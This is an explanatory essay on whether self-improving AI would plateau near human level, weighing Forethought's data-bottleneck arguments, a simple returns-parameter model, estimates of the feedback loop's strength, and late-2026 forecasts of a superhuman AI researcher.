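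METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up measures how quickly people and AI make progress together, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic has automated half of its research. The share of work that AI completes from start to finish is a better measure of how independently it can work, but the work it can't complete may include the decisions that everything else depends on. A more direct test would give agents a fixed budget and several months to improve a model without human help, then compare the result with that of a team of researchers with the same budget.

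## How long a self-improving system would stay near human level

The two views conflict over what would happen to an AI that could do AI research without people. If the seed AI argument is right, the AI would keep improving itself, faster each time. If the imitation argument is right, the AI would run short of things to learn, because most of its knowledge would have come from humans. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow such a system down but would not stop its progress from accelerating.

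### When AI alone does as much research as people alone

The argument starts at a point Forethought calls AI-human parity. At this point, an AI company with its latest AI but no human researchers would make about as much progress as the same company with its human researchers but no AI developed after 2020. A real company would have both people and AI, and Forethought guesses that together they might achieve ten times as much as the people alone, because each is good at things the other does badly.

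An AI could match human researchers overall and still be very unlike them. It would run as many fast copies and would know far more than any person, but it would probably still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill, as current models do. Its ability at AI research would therefore depend on the enormous amount that people have already written about the subject. This would become a handicap once the AI needed better examples than people can supply, or techniques that no one had written about.

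### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best training data that developers can get from human experts and the things they have built. An expert's step-by-step record of designing an experiment is at the ceiling, and an undergraduate's attempt is below it. So far, developers have improved their data mainly by moving closer to this ceiling, filtering out poor web pages and increasingly paying specialists for examples. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Other companies turn existing software into exercises in which a model must build the same program itself.

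AI has to make its own data to get above the ceiling. One method is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search in much the same way. Another is to invent problems harder than any that people have solved, which works if checking an answer is easier than finding it. Both methods use a lot of computing power, so Forethought expects progress to slow once, when the data passes the ceiling, and then accelerate again from that lower speed.

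The slowdown may be small. Data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling can't matter very much. Mathematics fits this reasoning, since models went on to solve problems that no one had been able to solve. Research reports are a harder case because thinking for longer improves a report only if the model can tell which version is better. The models that Epoch AI tested preferred their own work to better work by people.

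### Techniques that no human has written about

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer, published in 2017. A model learns to work with transformers from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers and programs, and hardly at all from the original paper. If an AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist. The AI might therefore be as good as people at using techniques it inherited but worse at using the ones it created.

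Forethought uses the term "paradigm tax" for the extra work of training a model to master a new technique. Finding a technique takes less understanding than mastering it. Physicists, for example, understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917. A person could learn the new technique from a few papers, but a model that learns slowly would need a large and varied set of examples, which the AI would have to write. Models also often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people. A company could avoid this work by ignoring new techniques, but it would then give up any benefits they offered.

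The paradigm tax would disappear once AI could learn from as few examples as people do. Until then, Forethought argues, it would be about the same for each new technique, because people wouldn't have written about any of them. Given both the ceiling and the paradigm tax, Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

### Why a constant delay leaves the acceleration intact

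A simple model shows why a handicap can slow every step without stopping the acceleration. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software and $E$ the total research effort spent on it so far, and suppose that

$$S = E^{\,r}$$

The exponent $r$ is the returns parameter, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the computers can run.

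To double $S$, total effort must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the one before, and twice as many researchers supply it. If $T_n$ is the time that doubling number $n$ takes, then

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

With $r = 2$, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort as the last but takes only 0.71 times as long. With $r = 0.5$, each needs four times as much effort as the last and takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months, or 18 if a data problem makes every doubling 50 percent longer.

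| | First doubling | Second | Third | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 2$ | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | about 41 months |
| $r = 2$, with the delay | 18 | 12.7 | 9 | about 61 months |
| $r = 1$ | 12 | 12 | 12 | no limit |
| $r = 0.5$ | 12 | 24 | 48 | no limit |
| $r = 0.5$, with the delay | 18 | 36 | 72 | no limit |

The delay adds 20 months to the total for $r = 2$, but each doubling still takes 0.71 times as long as the last. Removing the delay also would not stop a process with $r = 0.5$ from slowing down. For $r = 2$, the model implies infinitely many doublings in 41 months, which nobody expects, so it must stop being accurate before then, perhaps after the software has become thousands of times as efficient.

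Forethought's conclusion depends on the delay factor staying the same at every step. If the factor grew with each doubling, it could cancel the acceleration. The steps would stop getting shorter if it grew by 41 percent per doubling with $r = 2$, or by 12 percent with $r = 1.2$. Nobody has measured how the factor changes. It might grow because human experts could still help build exercises just above their own level but would become less useful further up. It might also shrink as the AI became able to learn from fewer examples.

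### How many doublings the human range covers

The model doesn't specify how many doublings separate an AI that matches human researchers from one that clearly surpasses them. How much that number matters depends on $r$.

| $r$ | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 7 years | more than 1,000 years |

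With $r = 2$, a range more than three times as wide takes only about a year longer to cross. But if $r = 0.5$, the width of the range determines whether an AI with a fixed set of computers and no human help is delayed briefly or plateaus permanently. In practice, companies keep adding more computers and human help.

A doubling in efficiency might only let the same AI researcher run on half the hardware, without making it smarter. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that models of this kind describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor. He treats them as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

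### Estimates of the returns parameter

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to estimate the returns from historical data. If efficiency and effort have both grown steadily for some time, then

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Efficiency grows as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of performance. Effort is a weighted combination of researchers and the computers they use, with weights based on how much companies spend on each.

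For example, suppose a third of the budget pays for researchers and the rest for computing power, and that each year the number of researchers doubles and computing power grows 3.3-fold. Effort then grows at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{3}\ln 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 3.3 \approx 1.03$ per year. These inputs are close to published estimates. However, some published estimates of efficiency growth imply that $r$ is above 1 and others that it is below 1.

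| Estimated growth in efficiency | What it covers | Resulting $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.89 |
| 3-fold a year | Pretraining in general | 1.07 |
| 10-fold a year | All stages of training | 2.24 |

*The last column is calculated from the example above.*

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill calculated central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 from the history of three subfields of AI (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half of full automation. In the simple model, the first doubling would have to take two to six months instead of twelve for this to happen, which is fast but not far from the higher estimates of recent progress.

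The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are less optimistic, concluding that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. But progress can still accelerate, as it does at $r = 2$, where each doubling takes 41 percent more effort than the last. Rising difficulty prevents acceleration only if it grows faster than the AI workforce.

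The value of $r$ could also change. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding AI agents to a problem produces more repetition and wasted work, which would lower $r$. Progress could stall, too, when AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training spends half its computing power on one procedure and half on another, and AI can improve only the second. Making that procedure 100 times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't even double. Cunningham and colleagues consider such temporary "growth spurts" likely.

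### How strong the loop is now

Naam calculated in September 2026 that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects progress to remain very fast compared with other technologies. But he doubts that even fully automated research would lead to runaway growth in AI capabilities without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each improvement would still be harder to find than the last.

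Cunningham and colleagues put the loop much closer to the threshold. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, which implies a strength of roughly 0.6. The 9 percent figure is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which tend to be too high. However, the gain per point has been increasing.

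A loop can speed up research considerably even if it can't sustain itself. As in Yudkowsky's row of dominoes, a loop of strength $k$ multiplies the effect of outside effort by $1/(1-k)$. Naam's figures give a multiple of 1.1 to 1.25, and those of Cunningham and colleagues give 2.5. METR's later measurements at Anthropic suggest that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, which would correspond to a strength of about 0.4. This estimate is rough because it assumes that research has settled at its new pace. But Naam based his argument partly on the absence of visible acceleration, and METR has since reported some.

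These numbers don't measure what would happen after full automation. If AI supplied all the effort, doubling its efficiency would double the effort, and the loop's strength would equal $r$. So people who agree that today's loop is too weak can still disagree about whether it will stay too weak.

### Computing power, time and missing data

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a shortage of computing power may limit what a larger AI workforce can do. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments sometimes predict what will work in a large model, and better prediction methods might reduce the need for large ones.

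Forethought is confident about data but concedes that some techniques only pay off when a model trains with more computing power. If progress would be half as fast without growth in computing power, the value of $r$ for a fixed stock of computers would be half the historical estimate. Halving Ho and Whitfill's range gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold. This is the strongest argument against a runaway process, and it doesn't depend on whether AI learns by imitating humans. It would weaken if AI earned enough money for companies to keep buying more chips.

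Training takes time as well, and a large run can last three months or more. Ord shows that growth can't approach infinity by a finite date unless the time for each trip around the loop shrinks toward zero. Suppose that $r$ is 2 but every doubling requires a three-month run. The first four doublings would take 31 months in total, each shorter than the last, and every later doubling would take three months. The growth rate would then stop rising, but the software would still become 16 times as efficient every year. Companies might shorten the loop by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

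The dispute over data is mostly about knowledge that people have never written down. In the July 2026 Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed argues that AI research involves many skills learned through experience, from judging ideas to running enormous groups of computers. He expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Such delays could add several years. Reed also thinks an automated researcher would be worst at inventing entirely new methods.

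Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, describes the same shortage from experience. To teach models to resist attacks hidden in the text they read, his staff need experts in carrying out such attacks, and only a limited number are available to hire. He says that building exercises too quickly produces "slop".

Forethought partly explains how AI could improve at real tasks. An AI company does AI research itself, so it can watch its models fail at that work and design exercises to fix the failures. Forethought expects AI to have invented a more efficient way of learning by the time it takes on work elsewhere in the economy. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience, and a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need much less. Learning methods also transfer between subjects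 much better than trained models do. AlphaZero's method worked for chess and Go, although a network trained on one can't play the other.

This answers Reed only if AI gets as far as automating AI research. Forethought accepts that missing data could significantly delay that, especially if skills learned by reinforcement learning don't carry over well to new tasks. So Forethought's argument is compatible with a plateau just below parity, but not with a long one just above it.

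### The forecasts of November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the best-known skeptics about how efficiently models learn. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He thinks AI will equal the best AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months.

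Patel's main reason is AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where it could check its answers and practice endlessly. He thinks AI research is similar, because an experiment shows whether a change makes training more efficient. He expects many of the gains to come from persistence and from connecting known ideas, which current models do well. He cites a researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

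Ord objects that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved some of the hardest problems without this ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants a better model and can do without the theory. An automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would also do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

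The inference is reasonable for tasks with a clear score. But a computer can check a mathematical proof with little computation, whereas testing an idea about training AI can take a large experiment, so 50 times as much work doesn't necessarily produce 50 times as many results. Models are also still poor at choosing between research ideas without running experiments first.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, changed its mind in the same week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI with a team of the world's best researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass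 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened on schedule, they would be about a year or less apart.

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an AI speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was below 4 percent. The group then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

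| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

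The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods use information from one company. METR's estimate for that company also has a wide range. The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. The Independent reported in January, in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, that the group had recently pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. By April, it expected AI to replace human programmers about a year and a half sooner than it had forecast three months before, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and says that many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier.

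### Four pathways beyond human level

A weak self-improvement loop would not be enough to keep AI at human level. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AI with the intelligence of a median person to superintelligence:

1. Developers keep scaling up current methods with more computing power.
2. Someone discovers a fundamentally better method.
3. Very large groups of AI systems achieve together what no single one could.
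4. AI improves itself.

The pathways can also combine. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and software efficiency grows 3-fold. Multiplied together, these trends give developers the equivalent of about ten times as much computing power every year, before counting any feedback from AI. Even if spending stopped growing, a task that costs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years.

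Obstacles could slow each pathway. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026) lists three: a "data wall", the speed of experiments in the physical world, and an "abstraction barrier", the difficulty of discovering truly new concepts from raw data. The data wall is mainly a problem for scaling, and Genewein and colleagues think AI might overcome it by learning from its own experience. The abstraction barrier would matter most for finding a better method. It is also closest to the old claim about imitation, because a system that learned its concepts from people might be unable to form better ones.

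Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count. Copies can share what they learn and run faster on better hardware, and these advantages grow with computing power. However, Genewein and colleagues call a system superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. AI could therefore surpass every individual and still take a long time to meet that standard.

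This is a new form of the 2002 coincidence argument, since AI would stay near human level only if all four pathways failed at about the same point. But the pathways aren't independent, because each needs a great deal of computing power. If computing power stopped growing, all four would weaken. The timing of such a halt wouldn't depend on how close AI was to human level, but if it came in the next few years, AI would still be close to that level in much professional work.
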